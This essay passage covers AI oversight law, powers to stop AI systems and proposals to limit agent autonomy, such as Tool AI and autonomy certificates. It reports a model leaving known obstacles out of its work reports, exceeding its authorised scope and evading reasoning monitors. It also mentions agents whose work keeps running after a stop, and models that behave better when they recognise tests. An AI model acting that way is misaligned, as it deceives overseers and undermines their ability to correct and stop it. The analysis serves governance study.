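Developers can still hold back a model despite competition, though competition may have kept one recent delay short. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because of problems with how it stayed within its authorised scope and told users what it had done. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In some tests, it is also better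 at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults it had found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

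The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system that works alone could comply if somebody could monitor, override and stop it. The article also applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It probably doesn't cover the retail manager's pricing agent, but it would cover an agent that tackled the fall in sales by choosing which staff to dismiss.

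These duties don't apply yet. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date covers AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Companies may still prepare early, since a product designed now could be on sale when the duties begin.

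Legal duties to stop AI systems are rare elsewhere too. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to be able to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. The United States has no federal law of this kind, and state laws mainly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

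The American government has nevertheless stopped models by other means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored full access only on 1 July. The measure was blunt because it cut off cautious users of a chat assistant as well as people running unsupervised agents.

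Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no attempt to stop the system in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means, while for harms such as false information they more often lacked the legal authority. The classifications may contain errors, but they suggest that a legal power to stop agents won't achieve much unless developers also build a way to stop them.

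A stop button works only if someone presses it. Perez describes a fatal accident in February 2026 in which a man became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee pressed the clearly marked stop button. Stopping an agent is harder, because the person in charge may not notice the harm, and the agent may have started work on other computers that continues after the agent itself stops.

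### Proposals to limit autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would go much further than Article 14. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that nobody should build a system with all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Narayanan also described three properties that don't currently go together, but his claim was about reliability. Aguirre expects developers to combine his three, so he wants governments to prevent it.

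His alternative is "Tool AI", which covers more than systems that only give advice. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples that are each strong in only one of autonomy, generality and capability. A bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of these properties would be allowed but would need much more care. People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it.

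Aguirre proposes limits on computing power, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, which raises $C$ in the earlier rule. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing £1 million of harm to other people, an expected harm of £1,000. If victims can prove negligence only one time in five, the developer expects to pay £200, so it would release the agent for any profit above that. With strict liability, it would need a profit above £1,000. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability, which would make tools more attractive to build.

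The boundary would be hard to enforce. Tallinn's "master" program showed how easily somebody could turn a capable adviser into an agent, and current harnesses do much the same. A regulator would therefore have to consider what users could build around a model as well as what its developer sells. Aguirre also accepts that his approach would delay some benefits, including medical ones. How much the delay would matter depends partly on whether Gwern is right that agents are more intelligent than tools.

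In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. That is a reason to limit autonomy even in a system well short of AGI, whereas Aguirre is mainly concerned with the combination. But risk alone doesn't determine how much autonomy is right, because a person who has to approve everything can also cause harm through delay or error. Feng and colleagues think fully autonomous agents might be justified where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment.

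They propose a more flexible limit, an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would work like this:

1. The developer gives an independent body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, a working agent and a written case that it stays at or below a certain level.
2. That body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the developer gets a certificate for that model, with those prompts and tools, in that environment.
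4. If any of these change, the developer must renew the certificate.

The manager's agent might have a level 3 certificate while it can only read sales data, and need a new one before it gets access to the pricing system. Requiring a new certificate when access changes fits the evidence that behaviour depends on the harness as well as the model, but frequent updates could make renewal slow and expensive.

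The tests are a bigger difficulty. Feng and colleagues would measure autonomy by finding the least human help an agent needs to succeed. But a certificate has to establish that the agent won't go beyond its level even when it could succeed alone. An evaluator would need to test whether the agent still consults its user when asking is inconvenient, but models that recognise tests might behave better during them.

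### How products shape what models learn

Decisions about autonomy also affect what later models can do. A developer that expects to sell an agent for unattended coding has good reason to build training tasks in which the model works alone for hours and is rewarded for finishing. One that expects a person to approve each step has more reason to reward clear proposals and useful questions. Enough of this training builds the product decision into the model, and a user can't undo it by changing the permissions.

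For example, two companies could start with the same base model and train it for different products. The first sells an AI analyst that works overnight, so it trains the model to choose between competing explanations without help. The second sells an assistant for managers, so it trains the model to present the explanations and ask which to pursue. If somebody later gives both models the same unsupervised job, the second may do worse because it has had less practice at deciding. An observer could mistake this for a capability limit, although it resulted from the company's choice of product.

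Some evidence suggests that developers train systems for the autonomy they want. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other abilities and that major companies were putting vast resources into it. Agents became much better at long coding runs over the next two years. Feng and colleagues also suspect that benchmarks steer research towards automation, because most of them measure whether an agent finishes a task alone and not how well it works with a person.

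But coding would probably have improved fastest even if developers had paid no attention to sales, because the tests that catch errors in code also provide a reward for training. We therefore can't tell from coding how much of the improvement came from commercial choices. A better test would compare how quickly agents improved at two kinds of work that are equally easy to check, only one of which developers expected to sell as an unsupervised service.

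The same process could work in reverse. If developers keep models off the live internet during training, the models will have to practise on copies of websites and might become worse at handling real ones. Strict limits on security work could also give developers less reason to train models for the parts that are permitted. The manager's request has a different problem, because companies are unlikely to sell an agent that fixes falling sales unsupervised until it works. Without that market, developers have less reason to build the slow and expensive training that might make it work.
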